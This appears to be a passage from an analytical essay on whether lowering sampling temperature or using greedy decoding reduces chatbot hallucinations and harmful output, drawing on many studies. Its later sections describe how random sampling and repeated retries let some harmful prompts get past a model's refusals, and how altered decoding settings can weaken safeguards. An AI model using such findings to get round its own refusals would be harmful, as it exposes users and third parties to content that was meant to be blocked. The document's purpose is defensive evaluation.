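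In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling manufacturer, compared five ways of changing the prompt to get more dependable answers. They left temperature off their list of remedies. They argue that a lower temperature can make answers vary less but can't prevent hallucinations that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model. They did not run an experiment on temperature.

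Their deployed system, for example, interpreted abbreviations such as "MAT" (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next. Greedy decoding might well have made the interpretation consistent, but it would not have ensured that the interpretation was correct. One of their five remedies was to put a glossary in the prompt.

### Three sources of error

The second premise treats errors as one kind of thing. It helps to separate at least three:

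- An unlucky tail draw, where the model ranks good tokens on top and the software happens to pick a bad one from far down.
- A modal error, where the model's most probable output is wrong.
- A corrupted distribution, where faulty software changes the logits or probabilities, so that they no longer reflect what the model learned.

The argument works for the first, as the earlier arithmetic for the Russian word showed.

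Suppose a customer asks how long the returns period is and the model makes a modal error, giving a wrong answer a probability of 0.55, the right one 0.35 and another wrong one 0.10. Plain sampling is wrong 65% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, the three probabilities are squared to give 0.3025, 0.1225 and 0.01, then divided by their sum, 0.435. The right answer's share falls to 28%, so the error rate rises to about 72%. Greedy decoding is wrong every time. Top-k with $k = 2$ helps slightly because it removes the third answer and leaves the other two in the same proportion.

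Swapping the first two probabilities, so that the right answer has 0.55, reverses nearly everything:

| Setting | Error rate, right answer at 0.35 | Error rate, right answer at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 65% | 45% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 61% | 39% |
| T = 0.5 | 72% | 30% |
| Top-k, k = 2, with T = 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Whether the fallback reduces hallucinations therefore depends on whether the model ranks the right answer first. A defender of the fallback can reasonably argue that it usually does. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gives a probability of 55% are right 55% of the time, and so on. Across many questions whose three possible answers have probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, greedy decoding is wrong 45% of the time. Plain sampling is right with probability $0.55^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.435$, so it is wrong 56.5%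 of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is wrong about 52% of the time. For a calibrated model and a single-token answer, taking the top choice never does worse on average than sampling.

This seems to me the best argument for the fallback, and it is an argument about averages.

With greedy decoding, the remaining errors all fall on questions for which the model ranks a false answer highest. Every customer who asks one of these questions gets the same false answer.

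An operator handling an incident is also dealing with an atypical question. In the opening case, a chatbot told 10,000 users that returns were free. Unlucky draws of low-probability tokens would have produced scattered, varied mistakes. A false statement repeated to thousands of people is very likely the model's top choice, in which case lowering the temperature would give it to the remaining customers too.

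An engineer can check this by asking the same question several times before changing the settings. Pesaranghader and Li recommend a version of this check with a temperature above zero, because a hallucination from an unlucky path tends to show up as an outlier. In the example with the right answer at 0.35, five plain samples would all agree only about 6% of the time, so the engineer would probably notice the uncertainty. Under greedy decoding, all five would give the same wrong answer. A majority vote over the plain samples would usually still pick the wrong answer, but their disagreement is useful evidence, and lowering the temperature first removes it.

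### Why modal errors are to be expected

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect false answers even from a model with error-free training data. They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Test this judge on an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones, and call its error rate $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$. The rate at which the model generates false statements then satisfies

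$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$, which has a different meaning here from the one above, measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the second term is small. Standard training also tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it has to produce false ones.

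The paper turns this into a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A company's returns period is similar, because a model can't infer 14 days from the company's name.

The bound applies to the model's whole output distribution, so extending it to errors under greedy decoding is an inference, though a fairly safe one for facts the model never learned. If the model has no real evidence for any date, its top-ranked date is right about once in 365 times, and greedy decoding repeats one wrong date instead of producing many.

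Two small trials in the paper show the difference. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time (the correct answer is 1). A lower temperature might have made the birthday answers agree, but probably not on the right date. In the letter-counting trial, the model very probably ranked a wrong number highest already.

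The paper also claims that testing encourages guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it covers give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to score well end up with models that guess. Lowering the temperature can then make an admission of uncertainty even less likely. Suppose a model that lacks the policy answers "30 days" with probability 0.5, "14 days" with 0.3 and "I'm not sure" with 0.2. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "I'm not sure" falls from 20% to about 11%, and under greedy decoding it falls to zero. The fallback would make "I'm not sure" more common if it were the top answer, but the way developers test models makes that less likely.

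Models can also make modal errors when they have the relevant knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They kept only trivia questions that the model got right under greedy decoding and in five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They then added a harmless-looking introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the cases where greedy decoding now gave a wrong answer. Because greedy decoding produced these errors, they are all modal errors in the sense that matters here.

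The researchers then measured how certain the model was, for instance by the probability of the first token of its answer. They chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. About 20% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had at least 0.9. At that level, lowering the temperature or top-k hardly matters, because plain sampling already gives the wrong token at least 90% of the time and greedy decoding always gives it.

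These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers, and the researchers chose introductions that provoke errors. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, although the largest was no less certain of its errors than a smaller one from the same family. Different introductions produced many of the same confident errors, so these errors do not look like noise. The overlap was 27% for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, against under 4% for randomly chosen errors.

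The result also weakens the argument from calibration. Simhi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which companies use as chatbots, were less well calibrated than the base models. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a similar result for GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not after. Overconfidence alone doesn't make greedy decoding a worse choice, because it needn't change which answer the model ranks first, but it does remove the guarantee that this answer is the most likely to be correct.

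### When the software is at fault

The argument also fails for the third source of error, because both premises about the tail assume that the probabilities came from a working model. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving software made some Claude models put out-of-place characters into their replies. With such a fault, a token's probability may have little to do with what the model learned.

How well the fallback works then depends on how much the fault raises the bad token's logit. In the earlier five-token example, the Russian word has a probability of 1%. Suppose a fault adds a fixed amount to its logit.

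| Added to the logit | Plain sampling | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 17% | 9% | 19% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 100% |

With a small fault, both settings still work. When the fault adds 3, the Russian word rises to third place, and top-k with $k = 3$ makes it slightly more common. When the fault adds 5, the word ranks first and every restriction makes it more common. Customers see a Russian word in an English reply in each case, so the engineer can't tell from that alone whether to lower the temperature. How often the word appears is a better guide, since a word that appears at the same point in most replies is probably near the top of the ranking.

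A fault can also be in the sampling code, which runs after the model computes its logits. The operator would then be relying on that faulty code to apply the new limit.

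## Do these settings reduce factual errors in tests?

These settings usually reduce factual errors only a little. When researchers lower the temperature of a healthy model from about 1.0 towards 0, accuracy tends to rise by a few percentage points or to change too little to measure. Some models gain much more, mainly because they were failing to finish their answers at the higher temperature. A top-k limit helps less than a lower temperature does. Results conflict in the tests that most resemble the false returns policy, where a model states something fluent but untrue.

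### Multiple-choice exams

In 2024 plenty of guides recommended a low temperature for factual work, but few gave any evidence. Renze and Guven tested the advice on nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024). They took 100 multiple-choice questions from ten problem sets in areas such as medicine, law and maths. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0.0 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. GPT-3.5 also took a longer exam of 1,000 questions.

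No model's accuracy changed significantly. For GPT-3.5 on the long exam, the p-value was 0.403, so if temperature had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur about 40% of the time. Above a temperature of 1.0, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy on the short exam fell to zero at about 1.6.

The statistical test could easily have missed a real gain of several points. It assumes that each temperature was scored on a separate set of questions, but the questions were the same every time. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore hide any small difference between temperatures. With separate questions and no temperature effect, the test statistic would average about 10, but it was below 4 for seven of the nine models. Most models' accuracy did fall slightly as the temperature rose.

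The models got most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which helps explain why the effect was so small. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and gives the right answer a probability of 95% on 80 of them and 5% on the other 20. Plain sampling scores 77%, a temperature of 0.5 scores 79.8%, and greedy decoding scores 80%, so the operator can gain at most three points.

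GPT-3.5 showed significant differences on two of the ten problem sets, analytical reasoning from a law school admission test and maths from the SAT. Renze and Guven traced these to all-or-nothing behaviour at a temperature of 0. Accuracy on individual questions rose or fell, but the average stayed about the same. They still recommended a temperature of 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy.

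### Thirteen open models

La Rosa tested thirteen models with publicly available weights and 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, two of them released in 2026. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. Each model answered 50 questions from each test three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. It could use up to 512 tokens to reason through and answer each GSM8K question, and up to 1,024 for each MMLU-Pro question.

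When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48% to 10%, and Llama-3.2-3B from 40% to 3%. The other seven lost at most 10 points, and Qwen3-4B lost none. On GSM8K, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B had large drops, of 30 and 38 points.

La Rosa also found that as correct answers declined in the six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the token limit or contained no gradable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. The share with a clear but wrong answer fell or stayed flat. One response from Llama-3.1-8B starts with a sensible plan for calculating gross profit and ends in a string of unrelated words.

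Lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.7 therefore saved answers that would otherwise have turned into noise or never finished, but it didn't reduce the number of complete, wrong answers. This is encouraging for an operator whose chatbot has started writing gibberish, but much less so for one whose chatbot is promising free returns that the company doesn't offer.

Fragility seems to depend partly on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but had different later training, and Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points while Llama-3.1-8B lost 38. The serving software doesn't seem to cause the losses. When La Rosa ran Llama-3.2-3B through a second program at full numerical precision, it lost 36 points, compared with 37 in the main test.

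A temperature of 1.3 is above the usual defaults, so the change between 0.7 and 1.0 matters more to most operators. Over that range, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48.0% to 38.0% on MMLU-Pro, and Hermes-3 fell slightly more, from 46.7% to 36.0%. La Rosa writes that twelve of the thirteen models, all but Llama-3.1-8B, held their accuracy at temperatures used in practice, which the Hermes-3 result doesn't quite support. But when La Rosa ran Hermes-3 again for another part of the study, it scored 42.7% at both temperatures. With 50 questions, a change of this size is hard to tell from noise.

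Another limit is that the 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, because La Rosa took the first 50 from a file sorted by subject. A second set covering all 14 subjects gave a similar pattern on the three models tested on it. Mistral-7B counted as robust, but it scored only about 30% on both tests at temperature 0.7, so it had little accuracy to lose.

### Greedy decoding against sampling

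An operator switching on the fallback would probably lower the temperature from a default of around 1.0 to near 0. La Rosa's appendices allow a comparison of these two settings for ten of the models. The table shows their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, with the models that collapsed at a temperature of 1.3 listed first.

| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 0.7 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (fragile) | 39.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
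| Hermes-3-8B (fragile) | 42.7% | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (fragile) | 58.7% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B (fragile) | 41.3% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 30.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.7% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.7% | 63.7% | 61.0% |

Switching from a temperature of 1.0 to greedy decoding raised the four fragile models' scores by an average of 8.4 points and the other six models' by about half a point. On GSM8K, the fragile models gained just under 4 points on average and the others just over 1. However, Gemma-3-12B's score on MMLU-Pro fell by almost 6 points with the same change.

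These figures are some of the better evidence for the fallback, because greedy decoding did better than a temperature of 1.0 in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and test. But they are rough, because each version of a model gave only one greedy answer per question and the paper gives no confidence intervals for this comparison. Three of the four fragile models got the full set of tests only because they had already lost accuracy at higher temperatures, so 8.4 points is probably more than an operator should expect from a model picked at random.

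Operators can test in advance whether their model is fragile at higher temperatures. In La Rosa's tests, as the temperature rose, a growing share of the fragile models' responses hit the token limit or lacked a final answer in the requested form. A team could run its own prompts at 0.7 and 1.3 and count these failures without an answer key. If they are much more common at 1.3, a lower temperature would probably help.

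### What top-k adds

Top-k appears to give no benefit on the models that hold their accuracy. La Rosa tested k = 40 on six of them, making 24 comparisons with plain sampling across the two tests at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Top-k scored about 0.1 points higher on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 2.3. Two of the 95% confidence intervals were entirely below zero, and none was entirely above it.

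The other truncation rules did no better. The largest gain in 96 comparisons across top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ was 3.3 points. The tests could still have missed a useful benefit, since La Rosa's 95% upper bound on the largest true gain is 9.0 points. That bound comes from pooling several versions of each model, compressed to different degrees. For the least compressed versions alone, the bound is 16 points.

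Truncation can recover some of the accuracy lost at a high temperature. At a temperature of 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.0% on MMLU-Pro with plain sampling and 26.8% with top-k. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 without truncation raised the score to 47.8%, about twice the improvement. Adding top-k at 0.7 raised it to 51.2%, but that gain is small enough to be chance. Top-k at 1.3 likely helped less than lowering the temperature partly because a limit of 40 still leaves up to 39 alternatives to the best token, and the high temperature makes the poor ones more likely. An operator who can lower the temperature should get most of the available benefit from that alone.

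The same pattern helps explain a dispute over min-p. Its developers reported higher accuracy on GSM8K in tests of Mistral-7B at temperatures of 1.5 to 3. Schaeffer and two co-authors reanalysed the evidence, allowing the same number of attempts to find good settings for each truncation rule, and could not distinguish min-p's gains from those of the other rules. La Rosa's results are compatible with both findings. Several truncation rules can recover accuracy at high temperatures, while a stable model at ordinary temperatures has no lost accuracy to recover. The dispute therefore gives an operator little reason to prefer min-p for a safe mode.

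### Translation, summaries and instructions

Deployed models do more than answer exam questions with a single correct answer. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open models, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, on six abilities at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. They kept top-p at 0.9 throughout, which excluded the least likely tokens at every temperature.

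The models followed instructions about equally well at temperatures between 0 and 1. Above 1, performance dropped abruptly, at higher temperatures for larger models. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters broke down between 1.0 and 1.3, those with 6 to 13 billion between 1.3 and 1.6, and the largest, which weakened only moderately, between 1.6 and 1.9. Summarization performance followed a similar pattern, except that the largest models showed no clear breakdown.

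Translation suffered most from high temperatures and did best near 0. On questions about cause and effect, the medium and large models improved slightly at a temperature of 1.3, so a lower temperature isn't always safer, even for reasoning. GPT-3.5 graded those answers and the tests of creativity and instruction following, and the researchers acknowledge that its grades are hard to verify without checking each one by hand.

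Li and colleagues also tried top-k limits of 2, 5 and 10, which are closer than 40 to what a cautious operator might choose. On three models, they compared how performance changed with temperature under each limit. For causal reasoning, translation and learning from examples in the prompt, the curves were almost identical in shape, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. For creativity, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.57. But curves with the same shape can be at different heights, so this doesn't show that all three limits gave equally accurate answers.

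In a further experiment, the researchers chose the temperature for each prompt according to the ability it seemed to need. Compared with a fixed temperature of 1.0, this raised Llama-3.2-1B's average score on three language tasks from 25% to 49%. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 60.0% to 61.2%, and that of the much larger Mixtral-8x7B didn't change. Much of Llama-3.2-1B's gain came from a task with two possible answers, where its score rose from 20% to 50%, about what guessing would achieve. The 20% score suggests that many of its earlier answers were unusable, so a better temperature may have made more answers usable without making the usable ones more accurate.

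### Factual questions and supplied documents

In *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination*, Kabakuş (2026) tested how temperature and system instructions affect factual accuracy in three small models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the instructions had a significant effect in all three models, while temperature made comparatively little difference.

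Prompts that included worked examples gave the highest average score, 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a true answer in different words can score low. Telling the models to say "I don't know" when unsure brought their answers closer in meaning to the references but lowered their precision. An operator can also change the prompt during an incident, so the test directly compares two possible fallbacks, though only on models much smaller than most commercial chatbots.

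Many support chatbots answer from company documents that the software adds to the prompt. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on a similar task, answering medical questions from supplied passages. They used 400 questions from each of two datasets and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its facts matched those in a reference answer.

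Between temperatures of 0 and 1.0, the scores of three models varied by no more than about 0.02 on each dataset. The fourth model, Falcon-7B, was the weakest to begin with, and its score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on MesaQA, a set of consumer health questions, and from 0.45 to 0.39 on PubMedQA, which draws on research articles.

Lowering the temperature from 0.3 to 0 brought no consistent benefit. All four models scored slightly lower at 0 than at 0.3 on MesaQA, and slightly higher on PubMedQA. Most of Falcon-7B's loss on MesaQA came above 0.3, so lowering its temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 would have given the whole improvement without greedy decoding. However, the score measures similarity to a reference answer, so an answer can score well and still get the crucial fact wrong.

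### Invented software packages

Package hallucinations are a better test of the harm an operator fears. A model that writes code often names software packages for the user to install, and some of them don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. Researchers can count these errors in large numbers because they can check the names automatically against official package lists.

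In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7% didn't exist. The researchers then varied the temperature for four of the models, and all four invented more packages as it rose. For the two OpenAI models, the rate rose slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1 and steeply between 1 and 2, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4.

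Truncating sampling to the more likely tokens raised the rate of invented packages by 1.16% on average. The team tested top-p on all four models, and top-k limits of 5, 10 and 15 and several min-p values on the two open models. They had expected invented names to come from the unlikely tokens that these settings exclude.

A follow-up experiment suggests why truncation failed. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same invented name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The names that never reappeared look like chance samples, which a lower temperature should make rarer. The names that reappeared every time look like the model's most likely output, so greedy decoding would very probably keep producing them. These names are also more dangerous, because an attacker would rather register a name that the model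 produces reliably.

More recent work on packages is more favourable to the fallback. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in four programming languages. The baseline was a temperature of 1.0 with a top-k limit of 50. Switching to greedy decoding, which is close to the change an operator would make, gave the best average balance between inventing fewer packages and still recommending useful ones. It beat more elaborate methods that need a second model or access to a model's internal layers.

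The advantage disappeared when Djire and colleagues used hostile prompts containing made-up package names, which raised the rate of invented packages by up to 45 points. On these prompts, two other defences did better than greedy decoding and every other change to how the model chooses tokens. One looked up real packages and added them to the prompt, and the other had the model check and revise its own answer. The researchers also found that earlier methods had counted some modules built into a programming language as invented packages. This inflated the rate for Python by up to 9.4 points, so some of the older percentages may be too high.

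Temperature may have little effect on how often models invent crates, the packages used in the programming language Rust. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperatures from 0 to 2 and found no significant effect (p = 0.49). The rate of invented crates stayed between about 16% and 26%, and the choice of model made more difference than the temperature.

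Qwen2.5-Coder-32B invented between 20.65% and 21.10% of its crates at every temperature from 0 to 5, which is odd because a temperature of 5 should make most models produce nonsense. This may be because the software was also removing the least likely tokens, as llama.cpp does by default before it applies temperature. If so, part of the safe mode was already in place, and Qwen's result mostly shows that changing the temperature as well made no difference.

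The errors also look systematic. About 45% of the invented crates were real parts of Rust's standard library that the model had treated as separate packages, such as "thread" and "duration". Among the rest, 86% were within five character edits of a real name. These errors reflect partial knowledge of the right answer, and there is no reason to think that they come mainly from low-probability tokens.

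Newer models still make this kind of error. A talk on the programme of OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security group, presented results from applying Spracklen and colleagues' method to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models' overall error rates ranged from 4.62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.10% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Persistent failure also occurs in ordinary coding. In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT to write each function in a set ten times at different temperatures. The share of plausible responses hardly changed, but at higher temperatures ChatGPT produced at least one plausible version of more functions. At low temperatures it sometimes failed the same task every time, even a fairly simple one, so the fallback would make retrying less useful to a programmer.

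### False details in medical questions

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how often models accept and elaborate on false information in a prompt. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, they wrote 300 short medical cases, had physicians validate them, and planted a made-up detail in each. Changing the temperature gave no significant improvement, but a prompt designed to prevent these errors cut the average error rate from 66% to 44%.

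That is to be expected if the model's most probable response is to go along with the prompt. A support chatbot that reads an outdated returns policy is in a similar position. The model in the medical test had at least some chance of recognising the invented detail, but a chatbot usually can't tell that a plausible company document is out of date.

Developers of medical software still use low temperatures. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system for hospital bedsides and lists a temperature of 0.2 among the system's protections against hallucination. The setting is intended to make the output more consistent, with less variety in wording. The system also rejects any text containing a number that it can't trace back to the prompt. That check would catch an invented dose or test result at any temperature, whereas a temperature of 0.2 only affects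 how often the model writes one.

### Why the results differ

The starting temperature accounts for much of the disagreement. Nearly every study that tested temperatures above 1.0 found a range where performance fell sharply, while nearly every study that stayed below 1.0 found small changes. A vendor's chart showing a large benefit from "lower temperature" may therefore be comparing 0.2 with 1.5. Operators who already run at 0.6 or 0.7 have little to gain from lowering the temperature unless their model is one of the fragile ones. In La Rosa's tests, switching from 0.7 to greedy decoding raised MMLU-Pro scores by an average of 5.9 points for the four fragile models, compared with half a point for the other six.

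Models also respond very differently to the same temperature. Size explains some of the difference in Li and colleagues' tests, but it can't explain all of it. In La Rosa's study, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, held its accuracy, while Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and larger model from the same developer, lost 29 points. Operators therefore can't assume that a temperature that suited one model will suit its replacement.

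Longer answers seem more vulnerable to high temperatures, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on small chances. In La Rosa's study, the typical answer at a temperature of 0.7 ran to 398 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 212 on GSM8K. When La Rosa raised the temperature of three models to as high as 2.0, each collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. The two tests also differ in difficulty and subject, so length may not be the only cause. A lower temperature probably helps a bot that writes long reports more than one that gives opening hours.

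The results also depend on the kind of error counted. The largest improvements were in broken or unfinished output. The gains were usually small for complete, confident falsehoods, and the clearest successes against those came from better prompts or from looking up the correct information. Djire and colleagues' result for greedy decoding is the main exception, which comes from small models that started at a temperature of 1.0.

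### Reasoning models and real faults

Very little of this evidence covers the most capable reasoning models. Most of the models in these temperature tests were small open models or commercial ones from 2024 or earlier. Zheng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, but measured only one narrow kind of coding error. La Rosa ran a small check on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, using 25 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, accuracy stayed at about 95% on GSM8K but fell from 56% to 46% on MMLU-Pro. With reasoning mode off, the model lost only about 3 points on MMLU-Pro.

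That drop is consistent with the idea that long reasoning gives poorly sampled tokens more chances to cause errors. But a strong reasoning model might correct its own mistakes, which would make it less sensitive to temperature. One check on a model with 8 billion parameters isn't enough to determine which effect would be stronger in a much larger one.

In all of these studies, the researchers set the temperature before the model began and used models that were working normally, so they did not test switching on the fallback during a fault. In a real incident, a new prompt may be misleading the model, a software bug may be distorting its probabilities, or a customer's conversation may already contain a false promise. The medical cases with planted details come closest to a real incident, because the text given to the model there also contained errors.

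## Do these settings reduce harmful output?

A lower temperature makes a model more consistent about which requests it refuses, and with greedy decoding a model usually refuses a few requests that it would sometimes answer under random sampling. Neither setting makes the model refuse a request that it would normally answer. Results for other harms are mixed. In older models, less random settings produced less hostile text about social groups but made the models more likely to copy their training text in a single reply.

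### How a steadier model can do more harm

Suppose a support chatbot refuses a request for another customer's home address 70% of the time and a request for instructions on faking a receipt 40% of the time. It should refuse both. Greedy decoding makes the chatbot take its most probable course every time, so it never gives out the address and always explains how to fake the receipt. The table shows how many harmful answers 1,000 copies of each request would get.

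| Harmful answers | Plain sampling | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address (refused 70% of the time) | 300 | 155 | 0 |
| Fake receipt (refused 40% of the time) | 600 | 692 | 1,000 |
| Total | 900 | 847 | 1,000 |

Greedy decoding does worst here and a temperature of 0.5 does best. If more of the bad requests were like the request for the address, greedy decoding would do best.

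The example simplifies a refusal to a single choice between two options. A real model writes its refusal token by token, and several openings may share the probability of refusing. If "Sure" has 40% and three apologies have 20% each, greedy decoding starts with "Sure" even though the model would refuse 60% of the time under plain sampling.

### Refusals that sampling loses

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a model's refusals under greedy decoding persist under random sampling. They gave seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4, 2,650 prompts from three public test sets. Of these prompts, 1,300 called for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer. Each model replied to each prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times at each of three temperatures. Three other language models voted on whether each reply was a refusal,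 and their vote matched the majority view of three human readers on 45 of 50 replies.

The averages in the table cover all 21 combinations of model and test set. I used the paper's separate results to calculate the averages for a temperature of 1.0, where an operator would more often start.

| | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals that plain sampling kept, average | 96.8% | 91.9% |
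| Lowest and highest combination | 94.0% to 99.7% | 84.0% to 97.9% |
| Refused prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten samples, by model | 3.2% to 17.2% | 14.5% to 38.2% |

Going from a temperature of 1.0 to greedy decoding would therefore recover about 3% of these refusals. This small share matters more because users retry prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, about one in six refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts at a temperature of 1.0.

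These figures are biased in favor of greedy decoding, though, because they cover only prompts that it refused. Sampling can't refuse those prompts any more often than greedy decoding does, only less often. A full comparison must also include the prompts that greedy decoding answers and sampling sometimes refuses.

Howard and colleagues report enough about Llama-3.1-8B to compare sampling at a temperature of 1.0 with greedy decoding. With sampling, the model gave the right kind of response, a refusal or an answer, to 90.4%, 93.7% and 83.8% of the prompts in the three test sets. The greedy decoding scores, calculated from their results, are 90.5%, 93.8% and 84.0%, so switching to greedy decoding gained less than 0.2 points on each set. Llama was among the more consistent models at this temperature, and others might gain more.

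Greedy decoding has a clearer advantage over sampling at a temperature of 2.0, with models refusing an average of 3 percentage points more of the prompts that called for a refusal. Gemma-4-E2B was an exception on one test set, where it refused 83.5% of them with greedy decoding and 85.1% with sampling. In the largest test set, models using greedy decoding still failed to refuse between 12% and 26% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model. Not all of these prompts led to harmful answers, but lowering the temperature further can't increase refusals, because greedy decoding is already equivalent to a temperature of zero.

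The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a moderate top-k limit protects refusals. Six of the seven models already had a limit of 20 or 64, but Qwen3.8-27B, with a limit of 20, kept only 84% of its refusals on the largest test set at a temperature of 2.0. Words that begin a compliant answer are probably among the 20 most likely. Howard and colleagues didn't run the same models without top-k, so the effect of top-k alone is unknown.

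They also cite earlier work in which changing decoding settings weakened models' safeguards, so an operator should be careful about letting customers control them.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Howard and colleagues' own remedy, refusal-gated decoding, uses greedy decoding only to find out whether the model would refuse. It works like this:

1. The software processes the prompt once and stores the result for reuse.
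2. It starts a reply with greedy decoding. After each token, it compares the text with a list of that model's usual refusal openings, such as "I cannot".
3. If the text no longer matches any opening on the list, the software throws it away and samples an ordinary reply from the stored prompt.
4. If the text still matches, greedy decoding continues to the end, and the user receives the refusal.

The first few tokens are usually enough to identify a refusal because models refuse in such similar words. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". In all seven models, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state before it wrote anything scored a refused prompt higher than an answered one more than 99% of the time. These results give some support to the simplification that a refusal is one early choice.

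The method raised the average share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3% at a temperature of 2.0, and from 96.8% to 98.6% at 1.0. For prompts that greedy decoding doesn't refuse, it added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time, whereas generating a full greedy reply first nearly doubled that time. A variant that also uses the classifier added at most 0.5%.

At least 98.1% of the prompts that greedy decoding would answer still went to ordinary sampling, so their replies kept their normal variety. Lowering the temperature for everyone would take that variety away. But the method requires control over the serving software, and someone has to build the list of refusal openings for each model in advance.

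Most of the refusals that Howard and colleagues' method missed opened with a deflection, some pushback or wording that wasn't on the list. The method also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Howard and colleagues state that it adds no protection on harmful prompts that already get past greedy decoding. It therefore can't help with the fake receipt, because greedy decoding would answer that request.

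### Repeating the same harmful request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested 876 harmful prompts, whether or not greedy decoding refused them. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered every prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Larsen repeated each combination with five random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws, which produced 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

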